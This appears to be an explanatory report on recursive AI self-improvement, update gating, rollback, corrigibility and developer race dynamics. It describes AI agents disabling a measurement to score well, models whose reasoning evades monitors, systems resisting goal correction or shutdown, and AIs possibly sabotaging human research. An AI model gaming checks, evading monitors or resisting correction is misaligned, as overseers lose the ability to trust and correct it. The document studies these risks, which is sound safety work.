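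OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to break its instructions, so this change weakens other evidence about the model's safety. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of one model's attempts to break its instructions but only 60% of the next model's. If each model makes ten attempts, the monitor will catch about nine by the first and six by the second. The second model will look a third safer, even though it misbehaves just as often. Harder monitoring doesn't show that a model misbehaves more often, but it weakens any claim that the model has improved.

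OpenAI also shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests. The gate rejected this update even though the company had strong commercial reasons to accept it. We can't estimate the gate's false acceptance rate from this case, because that rate depends on how many unsafe models passed.

Public release decisions also leave out models that a company uses only internally. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and its staff were already using its most capable internal model in their work. Under the no-decrease promise, a model counts as an update once the developer adopts it, whether or not the public can use it.

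Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in the companies' own assessments. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report used a staff survey with too few people and questions that were too coarse. It also didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

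In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public version "overall understates" how much research was speeding up, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while the private version described a higher true figure as plausible. A company can therefore be right that the risk is low while giving outsiders a poor picture of how that risk is changing.

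### AI that repairs safety failures

Self-improvement can also make systems safer. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents it had assigned to alignment research had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This is the best evidence against the view that automation must erode safety. If AI can find and test repairs quickly, some of the speed that makes updates dangerous can also help make them safer.

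Ten successes are a small sample. Even if the ten failures had been chosen at random from a larger group, the agents might be unable to mitigate up to about 26% of that group, at 95% confidence, since 0.74 to the power 10 is about 0.05. The ten probably weren't chosen at random, because somebody had to know about a failure before making it a target. Mitigating a failure also doesn't necessarily eliminate it, and a repair can cause a new problem elsewhere.

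The Darwin Gödel Machine's attempt to stop agents from claiming to use tools they had not used had mixed results. The agent that scored 1.67 reduced the fault by a method it found itself, while the agent that scored 2.0 only disabled the measurement. Automated researchers do best when success is easy to measure, but the dangers that matter most for human survival may be ones nobody yet knows how to measure.

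### How fast the updates are coming

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, provides the most detailed outside evidence on the pace of self-improvement. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees. They also saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on the computing power used in training.

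Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before that.

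METR's overall estimate was that the models sped up well-specified tasks by a factor of about 2, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in its published documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, and Infobae reports that METR put the share at about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty. If that means four-fifths of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and wasn't yet doing most of the work by itself.

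Employees gave much larger figures for their own productivity. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

The index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster. However, METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR wasn't confident in that finding and that its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

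Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, since helping rivals speed up could itself increase the danger. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR's own team disagreed about some of the evidence.

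### Less time for each check

METR measured progress in ability, not the number of updates. A developer whose models improve 1.9 times as fast could release improvements of the same size more often, or larger ones on the old schedule.

If the improvements stay the same size, a 12-week gap between them shrinks to 12 / 1.9, or about 6.3 weeks. At the ends of METR's interval, it would be 8 weeks or 4.3 weeks. If the schedule stays the same, the testers keep their 12 weeks but must compare two versions that differ by almost twice as much. Evidence about the old version is then a poorer guide to the new one, and the new one is more likely to have abilities that the existing tests don't cover.

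Whether this leaves enough time depends on which parts of the work AI can also speed up. Suppose a full check takes ten weeks, with six spent writing tests and analyzing results and four spent watching how the model behaves with a small group of users. If AI makes the first part three times as fast, the check takes six weeks, which just fits into a gap of 6.3 weeks but not one of 4.3. Adding computers allows more tests to run at once but doesn't shorten the four weeks of observation.

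Using AI for the checks also makes the gate depend on systems much like the ones it checks. If the new version has learned to hide a fault, a reviewer built from the same model may miss it because of that similarity.

METR spent about 11 weeks at Anthropic on an independent assessment, mainly of the speed of research. A full judgement about the safety of each new model could take longer. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one new model in August or September and another in September or October, so an 11-week assessment could easily be out of date by the time it appeared.

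Small self-improving systems leave even less time to study each update. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in about two weeks, or roughly one every four hours. People could inspect its archive afterwards because the agents stayed in a sandbox. If each new agent had gone straight into use, the next would usually have arrived before anyone could study the previous one closely.

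## Changes that cannot be undone

The researchers could roll back a faulty Darwin Gödel Machine agent by deleting it and returning to an earlier one. A developer who can roll back an update needs much less certainty before adopting it, because a bad update wastes only the time it takes to notice and replace it.

Some updates destroy the means of correcting them. In November 1982, engineers sent new battery-charging software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars. The software accidentally overwrote the data that the lander used to point its antenna, and the engineers never regained contact. The error would have been easy to correct, but they could only send the correction over the radio link it had broken.

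Extinction is the clearest irreversible change, since nobody would be left to repair anything. A change in an AI system's goals could also be permanent if the system resisted every attempt to reverse it. People might then live for years after the update but be unable to prevent the extinction it had made likely.

### What rollback is worth

Let h be the probability that an update is harmful, and let c be the probability that people catch and reverse a harmful update before it does lasting damage. The lasting risk is then

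h × (1 − c)

Suppose an update has a 2% chance of being harmful and passing the developer's checks, and the developer has a 90% chance of reversing a harmful update before it does lasting harm. The risk of lasting harm is then 0.2%. If nobody can reverse the update, the risk is the full 2%. To get back to 0.2%, the developer would need checks that let through only a tenth as many harmful updates.

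A high value of c is hard to achieve because somebody must notice the harm, still be able to replace the system, and do so in time. If each of these has a 90% chance given the ones before it, c is only about 73%. Restoring the old weights also doesn't undo what the new version did in the world. For example, any instructions it published for making a pathogen would stay public. For an update that leads straight to extinction, c is zero.

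The value of c also depends on which harmful updates get past the gate. Suppose 5% of proposed updates are harmful. Four in five of these have obvious faults, which people would catch and reverse 99% of the time. The rest have hidden faults, which people would catch only 20% of the time. If the developer adopted every proposal, the lasting risk from each would be

0.04 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.0084

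or 0.84%. A gate that rejects every update with an obvious fault removes 80% of the harmful updates, but it lowers the lasting risk only to 0.80%. Nearly all the updates it rejects are ones that people would have reversed anyway.

### Why an AI may protect its goals

Whether people can reverse a change to an AI system's goals depends partly on whether the changed system lets them. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their goals from modification unless designers explicitly counteract this "drive". In an example from *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, a chess robot resists a change that would make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

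The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. One is keeping the final goal intact, because a future version of the AI without that goal is unlikely to achieve it.

If this is right, an update that damages a system's goals may also lower c, because the new version has the same kind of reason to protect its bad goals as the old version had to protect its good ones. A backup of the old version doesn't help if the new one can stop people from restoring it.

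Omohundro's website describes a few unusual cases in which a system would accept new goals. A system facing destruction might prefer a change that preserved some of its original goals, and a system with very little money might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. People would need a lot of power over a system to correct it in these ways.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when an agent keeps its goals. They imagine an AI that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug also lets it type a command that replaces its goal with one that gives full marks whatever happens. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates its plans:

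| Type of agent | How it evaluates a plan | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goals it will have later | It gives itself a goal that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | By its current goal, assuming that its way of choosing actions won't change | It may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | By its current goal, taking into account how its modified self will act | It resists correction |

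The realistic agent doesn't type the command, because its future self would stop trying to win at chess, and winning is its present goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing the best actions, every later version will also choose the best actions by the original goal. If a rewrite would make the agent act worse after some observation it considers possible, the rewrite has a lower expected value than leaving the agent alone, so an agent that chooses the best actions won't make it. The same argument applies to each later version.

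The proof assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite would make it do, which is a strong assumption when the successor is more capable than the agent. The proof also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. For example, the agent might leave its goal alone but tamper with the chess program so that it reports a win.

A realistic agent whose goal was human survival would avoid any update that, by its own estimate, lowered the chance of survival. But if its designers had defined survival badly, the agent would resist their attempts to fix the definition. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and add that the agent may also modify itself so that it stops learning what its designers want. The theorem therefore helps only if the goal is right from the start.

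### Small errors that grow

Real systems don't always choose the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that even a slight imperfection can undo the result. They consider an agent that discounts the future, so that each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. The agent always comes within ε of the best expected value, but may not reach it. After t steps of possible self-modification, the worst-case loss of future value is

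ε / γ^(t−1)

up to the maximum possible value, 1 / (1 − γ), if the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1.

If γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the maximum value is 100, so the initial error is one part in ten thousand. The loss can reach 1% of the maximum by step 459 and all of it by about step 918. It can grow this much because the agent gives very little weight today to a large harm in the distant future. A rewrite that lowers value by 1 point 458 steps from now lowers present value by about 0.01, which the agent may accept.

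Other flaws don't grow like this. If the agent chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal, a wrong model of its environment or the wrong discount rate, the worst-case loss is no larger after many self-modifications than it was at the start. That loss can still be very large, and if the starting error is large enough, it could cause extinction without growing. For an error of 0.01 in the agent's model of its environment, Tětek and colleagues' formula gives a worst-case loss of about 99.5 out of 100.

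These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent from outside, so their result is a good reason to want outside correction but doesn't show how well it would work.

### Whether an AI would fear its successor

An AI that protects its goals may refuse to build a more capable successor that might not share them. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that an improved AI threatens the original for the same reasons that a highly capable AI threatens people.

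An AI might hope to avoid the danger by giving its successor the goal that its own developers used in training. Salib replies that training often produces a slightly different goal from the one developers used. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so the AI learned to collect them all. When the researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

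Suppose an AI rewarded for making paper clips has learned to value bending metal. It trains a better successor with the same reward, and the successor learns to value casting metal instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but the original would consider it a failure and a rival for resources. To prevent this, the original would have to find its own learned goals among billions of weights and copy them into the successor, which nobody currently knows how to do.

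Whether an AI would stop improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities. Salib expects it first to recognize the danger of self-improvement, then to become able to improve itself, and only later to become able to reliably give a successor its own goals. Before gaining the third ability, it would know how to build a successor but would wait because doing so was dangerous. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human-level ability, at least if the AI systems can influence the decision.

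There is little sign of this so far, and METR found that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. That is only weak evidence against Salib's argument, because people were still directing the work and current models may not have the stable goals the argument requires.

Even if Salib is right, his argument only weakly supports the promise. An AI that rejected updates to protect its own goals might reject a repair that would make people safer, or accept a successor that shared its goals but was more dangerous to people. Salib also suggests that such systems might sabotage human AI research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. This could stop people from building something worse, but also from correcting the systems they already had.

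### Keeping a locked copy

Another way to limit the damage from bad successors is to keep the old version running. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) studies a population of programs that design their own descendants, while people decide each program's fitness, meaning how much computing power its descendants receive. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, but one round of redesign can change a program completely. Harris therefore arranges the programs in a branching tree in which no line of descent returns to an earlier point.

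In this model, fitness can fall towards zero if each program designs exactly one successor and each successor is worse than the last, because people then have no better program to choose.

Harris rules this out by adding "locked" copies, which only ever make identical copies of themselves. Every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself. If fitness has an upper limit, the population's average fitness then approaches the highest level that any line of descent can reach.

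The reason is that a locked line never loses what it has gained. Suppose a locked line has a fitness of 2, so that it doubles in each generation, while the rest of the population grows by a factor of 1.9. After 100 generations, the size of the locked line relative to the rest has increased by a factor of about 169. Even if it began at a hundredth of their combined size, it now outnumbers them, without anybody having to notice that the other programs are worse and order a rollback.

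But locked copies preserve whatever people reward, including faults. In one version of the model, a program gains fitness from being useful and deceiving the people who evaluate it. With locked copies and limited fitness, both usefulness and deception rise to the highest levels the programs can reach. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, which would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, but programs could still find ways to score well without being useful.

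The result is also about averages, but a single program may be enough to cause extinction. Harris notes that if one catastrophic program does unlimited harm, expected utility can fall without limit even as almost the whole population approaches maximum fitness. His model leaves out communication between AI systems and assumes that people keep control of the computers. A locked copy is a good safeguard against a gradual loss of ability, but it can't bring anyone back after a catastrophe.

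### Systems that accept correction

The main reply to worries about permanent goal changes is that designers can build AI systems that want people to correct them. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls a system corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. The system he has in mind tries to do what its overseer wants in the short term. The overseer wants a working off switch, so the system turns off when the overseer presses it.

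When an agent that protects its own goals builds a successor, it passes on any errors in those goals. A corrigible agent prefers a successor that shares the overseer's preferences, even if its own understanding of them is slightly wrong, because it knows the overseer would want them understood better. Christiano concludes that small errors tend to shrink from one version to the next. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam.

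For this to work, the system has to accept correction because the overseer wants it to. If it accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, a small difference in those values could make the system and the overseer adversaries.

A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of the correction. Suppose each update adds one unit of error and people remove a fraction k of the error already there. Suppose also that the system stops accepting correction once its error reaches 10. If k is 20%, the error levels off at

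1 / 0.20 = 5

and the system always remains correctable. If k is only 5%, the error heads towards 20, and it passes 10 at the 14th update. A single update that adds 10 units at once takes the system past the limit whatever k is. Christiano acknowledges that some small changes to a system could also have this effect, and that designers must build systems in which such changes are unlikely.

He expects correction to become easier as systems grow more capable, because they'll better predict what the overseer would object to. Predicting that people don't want to be misled seems easier than inventing a clever way to mislead them. But these predictions make people safer only if the system uses them to respect people's wishes. A system that has stopped doing so could use them to avoid being caught.

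*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay replying to Christiano and others, argues that repeated testing and repair will miss the most important faults. Its author compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake. They can quickly fix every leak that appears there, but the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To prepare for that, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

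After an AI has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims, its willingness to accept correction may fail in ways that earlier tests couldn't reveal. An honest AI might still give no warning, because it might not yet know how it would act in those conditions. The easiest repair is to train against the bad behaviour, but this may hide the fault without removing its cause.

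One response is to make these changes slowly, testing and retraining throughout. The essay replies that a highly capable AI may recognize the tests and pass them. Its author accepts that every fault developers fix improves the odds, but thinks the benefit soon levels off once the visible faults are gone.

The lake comparison is a persuasive warning against relying on tests alone, but the essay's conclusion that this path is "near guaranteed to fail" is much harder to support. That estimate is based on imagining faults that tests would miss, and the essay acknowledges that people who look for faults this way may overestimate the danger.

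Christiano and his critic in effect disagree about whether c rises or falls as systems become more capable. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of being harmful:

| Stage of development | c if correction gets easier | Lasting risk | c if correction gets harder | Lasting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 60% | 0.8% |
| Late | 99% | 0.02% | 10% | 1.8% |

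The two views predict the same results at the early stage, so successful corrections today are weak evidence about the late stage. Developers could learn more by measuring how c changes across several generations. For example, they could plant faults in each new version without telling the team that checks it, then count how many of those faults the team can find and reverse.

The researcher Max Harms proposes training AI systems with corrigibility as their only goal, so that no other goal gives them a reason to resist correction. In an interview with Wiblin, he says that essentially nobody has tested the idea in practice.

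### The value of waiting

People can wait before adopting an update they can't reverse. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied permanent choices such as building on wild land. They showed that if useful information may arrive later, it can be right to wait even when building now looks better on average, because waiting keeps both choices open. The benefit of keeping a choice open is called option value.

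The no-decrease promise can overlook this benefit. Suppose the survival probability is 0.80 with the current version. A proposed update has a 90% chance of being good, which would raise the probability to 0.88, and a 10% chance of being bad, which would lower it to 0.28. Nobody can reverse the update. Its average is

0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.82

so it passes. But suppose a test could tell the two cases apart, and that waiting for the result had no cost. The developer would adopt the update if it was good and otherwise keep the current version, which gives

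0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.872

Adopting the update immediately meets the guarantee but leaves the chance of survival 5.2 percentage points lower than it could be. "No worse than now" is too weak a standard for a permanent change because it allows a developer to take an avoidable risk.

A test can be useful without being perfect. If it detects a fraction s of bad updates and wrongly rejects a fraction f of good ones, the survival probability becomes

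0.82 + 0.052 × s − 0.072 × f

A test that detects 80% of bad updates and rejects 5% of good ones gives about 0.858. But one that detects 60% of bad updates and rejects 50% of good ones gives about 0.815, which is worse than adopting the update untested.

Rollback can do the same job as a test. If the developer adopts the update now and has a probability c of reversing it in time when it is bad, the survival probability is

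0.82 + 0.052 × c

When c is 90%, this is about 0.867, so waiting for a perfect test would add only half a percentage point, compared with the full 5.2 points when c is zero. Developers should therefore spend most of their testing time on the updates they would find hardest to reverse.

If the developer's stated plan for the baseline includes the test, the update has to beat 0.872 instead of 0.80, and it fails. But a careless developer with no plan to run the test can still use 0.80, and so faces a lower standard than a careful one. A better rule for permanent changes is to compare the update with the best course available, whether or not the developer intended to take it.

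### Exploring with a way back

Waiting helps only if people can learn something in the meantime, and some tests are themselves dangerous. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel studied this problem in reinforcement learning in 2012. Many learning methods assume that an agent can eventually get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption fails for a Mars rover that drives into a crater it can't climb out of.

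Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent explore only if the probability that it can return is at least a chosen level. The agent calculates this probability from its current beliefs about the environment. A rover might therefore avoid a steep slope at first, then try it after learning on gentler ground how well its wheels grip. Finding the best plan under this rule can take too much computation to be practical, so they developed a faster method that follows the rule but may miss some safe plans. In simulations that included Martian terrain, this method explored better than standard ones.

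A developer could apply the same rule to updates. Before giving a new version more access, the developer would require, say, a 99% chance of being able to restore the old version and cut off the new one. The developer could start in a sandbox, move to a few closely watched tasks, and extend the system's access only as the evidence that rollback would work improved.

The chance of return is only an estimate, and it leaves out any way the new version could escape that the developer hasn't imagined. The risks also add up over repeated steps, so for changes that could threaten human survival, each step would need a chance of return much higher than 99%.

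### When refusing is also permanent

Keeping the current version can close off options. Suppose an update would help detect a new pathogen early enough to contain an outbreak. If the developer refuses the update and the outbreak spreads, adopting the update a year later would be too late to contain it. The current version may also become harder to replace, for example if essential services come to depend on it or if it gradually learns to evade its monitors.

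The harm from delay limits how long the developer should wait. In the earlier example, a perfect test raised the survival probability by 5.2 percentage points compared with adopting the update at once. If each month of delay lowers that probability by one point, a five-month test gives about 0.822, slightly better than adopting at once, but a six-month test gives about 0.812, which is worse. If the test takes six months, the developer should adopt the update untested, despite the one-in-ten chance of a permanent fall to 0.28, unless someone can find a faster test or a reliable way to reverse the update.

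## Rival developers, delay and what companies promise instead

Waiting is harder to defend when a rival developer won't wait. Suppose two developers each have an update ready, and humanity's chance of survival depends on what both of them do:

| | Second developer holds | Second developer updates |
|---|---|---|
| First developer holds | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| First developer updates | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The first developer's update lowers the survival probability from 0.95 to 0.80 if the second developer holds off, but raises it from 0.80 to 0.85 if the second also updates. Each developer can therefore keep its no-decrease promise while updating, by assuming that the other will update too. If both do so, the survival probability is 0.85 instead of 0.95, although neither has broken its promise.

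An action's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what would exist anyway, given what others are doing. Here, an update raises the risk by 15 percentage points if the rival does not update and lowers it by 5 if the rival does.

Developers rarely know what a rival will do. If q is the probability that the rival updates, the survival probability is 0.95 − 0.15 × q if the developer holds and 0.80 + 0.05 × q if it updates. These are equal when q is 0.75, so a developer that cared only about survival would hold if it believed there was at least a one-in-four chance that its rival would hold too. A developer that also valued the profits from updating as much as five points of survival probability would hold only if it believed that chance was at least one in two.

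An update can also change what the rival does, and the developer has to account for this when comparing updating with holding. Suppose the rival has a 60% chance of updating if the first developer holds and a 90% chance if it updates. Holding gives a survival probability of 0.86 and updating gives 0.845, so the update breaks the promise. If the developer had assumed a 90% chance in both cases, it would have estimated 0.815 for holding and approved the update.

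Developers who can see each other's choices may avoid the worse outcome. If the first developer holds, an update by the second would lower the survival probability from 0.95 to 0.80. If the first updates, the second can raise it from 0.80 to 0.85 by updating too. A first developer who foresees this is choosing between 0.95 and 0.85, so the promise requires it to hold.

### Two neighbours with candles

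Conitzer (2026) analyses a similar choice using game theory in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* Each of two players chooses whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts it gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage r to both players.

If the damage adds up, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. When r is 3/4, each player gains 1/4 by starting, but if both start, each ends up at −1/2 instead of the 0 they would have had if neither had started. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. It occurs only when r is between 1/2 and 1. If r is below 1/2, both players gain when both start. If r is above 1, starting harms the player who does it, so neither has a reason to start.

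The result changes if a second process adds no danger, perhaps because recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does. Suppose r is 3/2. If the rival holds back, a player gets 0 by holding back and −1/2 by starting. If the rival has started, the player gets −3/2 by holding back and −1/2 by starting. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both players hold back and one where both start.

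Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and neither would light one if the other didn't, but if one already has candles burning, the other loses nothing more by lighting some too. He suspects that people would end up both lighting candles mainly out of habit, because they had always lit small ones before only large ones were available. He thinks neighbours and AI developers should be able to agree on the safer course.

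The truth probably lies between the two versions, as Conitzer says. Suppose the second process adds a fraction k of the damage that the first one does. Both outcomes are then stable if r is above 1 and k × r is below 1. When r is 3/2, this holds if k is below 2/3.

Conitzer's players care about private benefits, but the no-decrease promise concerns only survival. If r measures the danger to survival and the dangers add up, the promise forbids the second process even after a rival has started. If the dangers don't add up at all, the second process has no marginal risk and the promise allows it. The second process doesn't make people safer in either case, although it does in the table at the start of this section. The rival's decision to go ahead can at most reduce the marginal risk to zero, so a developer who claims to make people safer needs a further reason, such as an ability to detect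 or contain the rival's system.

When each developer counts only the risk it adds, a large danger can become nobody's responsibility. Suppose there is a 15% chance of extinction if any one of ten developers goes ahead, and the chance stays the same if the others do too. If all ten go ahead, each can say it added no risk, because the other nine were going ahead anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It also warns that officials afraid of falling behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

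### When profit-seeking firms slow down

Firms might still restrain themselves out of self-interest, because a catastrophe would end their profits too. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each develop their technology at any speed from zero to a set maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's technology is more advanced than safety research can handle, a disaster could strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

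One analysis finds that firms race when the risk is low and hold development to the pace of safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

A risk that is low by this standard can still be terrible for everyone else. Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and 4% a year if both keep pace with safety research, and that the yearly risk of disaster is constant while they are ahead of that research. In the model, both firms earn more on average by racing forever if that risk is below about 6%. At a risk of 5% a year, they would rather race, although the chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is only about 61%. These firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if firms took society's losses into account.

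Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing technology is already too far ahead of safety research. If the leading firm is a year of full-speed work ahead, and safety research moves at 40% of that speed, catching up takes two and a half years. At a 5% yearly risk of disaster, the chance of one during the pause is about 12%. But if the firm continues at full speed, safety research never catches up.

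Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, but a race can still happen even when safety research is nearly as fast as development. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Another drawback of the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic is that they hide evidence rivals would want before trusting Anthropic to slow down.

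### The case against waiting for a guarantee

Some researchers take the danger seriously but reject the demand for a guarantee. Clune, who co-founded a company that works on self-improving AI, expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. He also believes humanity will inevitably build such systems, and concludes that people who care about safety should help build them.

Whether a careful developer raises the chance of survival by joining the race depends on how much it speeds the race up. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.80 if a careless developer wins and 0.88 if a careful one does. A careful developer who joins with an even chance of winning raises the average to 0.84. But if the faster race leaves less time for safety research, and this lowers the chance of survival by more than four percentage points, joining makes survival less likely overall. This can happen even if the technology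 is certain to arrive, because joining can make it arrive earlier.

Clune also argues that self-improvement methods can make AI safer. He and his colleagues have worked on programs that automatically search for surprising abilities and failures in leading models, so that developers can repair them. This is a good reason to expect some updates to raise the chance of human survival, but a weaker reason to adopt a more capable successor, because developers can also use such programs on the models they already have.

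Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls the ordinary use of AI to build better AI "weak recursion", and AI that develops its successor by itself "strong recursion". He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and OpenAI and almost none of strong recursion. He favors legally requiring human control of AI development but opposes a ban on weak recursion.

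He argues that such a ban would sacrifice large benefits, especially in medicine, and take away tools that every leading company relies on for safety work. He also points out that the software weaknesses an AI finds already existed. This argument about marginal risk is only partly convincing, because a flaw that one government already knew about becomes more dangerous when thousands of people can find it easily.

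Ball accepts that weak recursion could make the most capable systems significantly more dangerous within about a year. He therefore supports independent evaluators inside companies, audits, and public reports of worrying incidents.

The line between weak and strong recursion may be hard to draw, since a person can approve each step without understanding it. Conitzer gives the example of a judge who is deciding on bail and sees that a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, engineers will find it harder to overrule a very capable AI's favourable assessment of its successor.

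In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom considers the harm that delay itself can do. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, since everyone alive today will eventually die without it and many might live far longer if it is built. He argues that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting if only the interests of people now alive count.

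Some delays are still worthwhile. Suppose going ahead today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and 1% of people die each year from other causes. If developers go ahead now, a typical person has an 80% chance of living to enjoy the benefits. If they wait a year and safety work lowers the risk to x, the chance is 0.99 × (1 − x). This is above 80% when x is below about 19.2%, so waiting is worthwhile if the year's work lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Bostrom suggests that it may often be best to move quickly towards the ability to build superintelligence and then pause briefly before using it fully.

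The answer is very different if future people count as much as those alive now. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, from a utilitarian point of view, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The no-decrease promise is closer to this view, since it concerns only whether humanity survives.

### The case for slowing down

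In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that he cited the risks of loss of control, misuse and serious economic disruption. He expected progress to seem fast even after a slowdown, and wrote that companies must "make wise use of the time we gain".

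More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. Both this request and Amodei's call to slow down are less strict than a demand that developers stop until they can show the next model is safe.

The argument for the stricter demand is that if a developer can't tell whether an update would lower the chance of human survival, and the loss would be permanent, waiting has value because it keeps the choice open. Conitzer thinks nobody can truthfully call recursive self-improvement safe while its risks are so poorly understood. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused them of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic.

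But people who want to wait don't agree on what they are waiting for. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure an AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

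Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so much because the participants imagined different outcomes. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI that still worked mostly through computers. Others imagined AI that ran factories and built robots, or AI whose thinking people couldn't follow at all. Better computer security would help a lot in the first case and very little in the last. A developer that promises to wait until an update is safe therefore has to say which of these outcomes its evidence covers.

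The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call to slow down, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and US President Donald Trump opposed it. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

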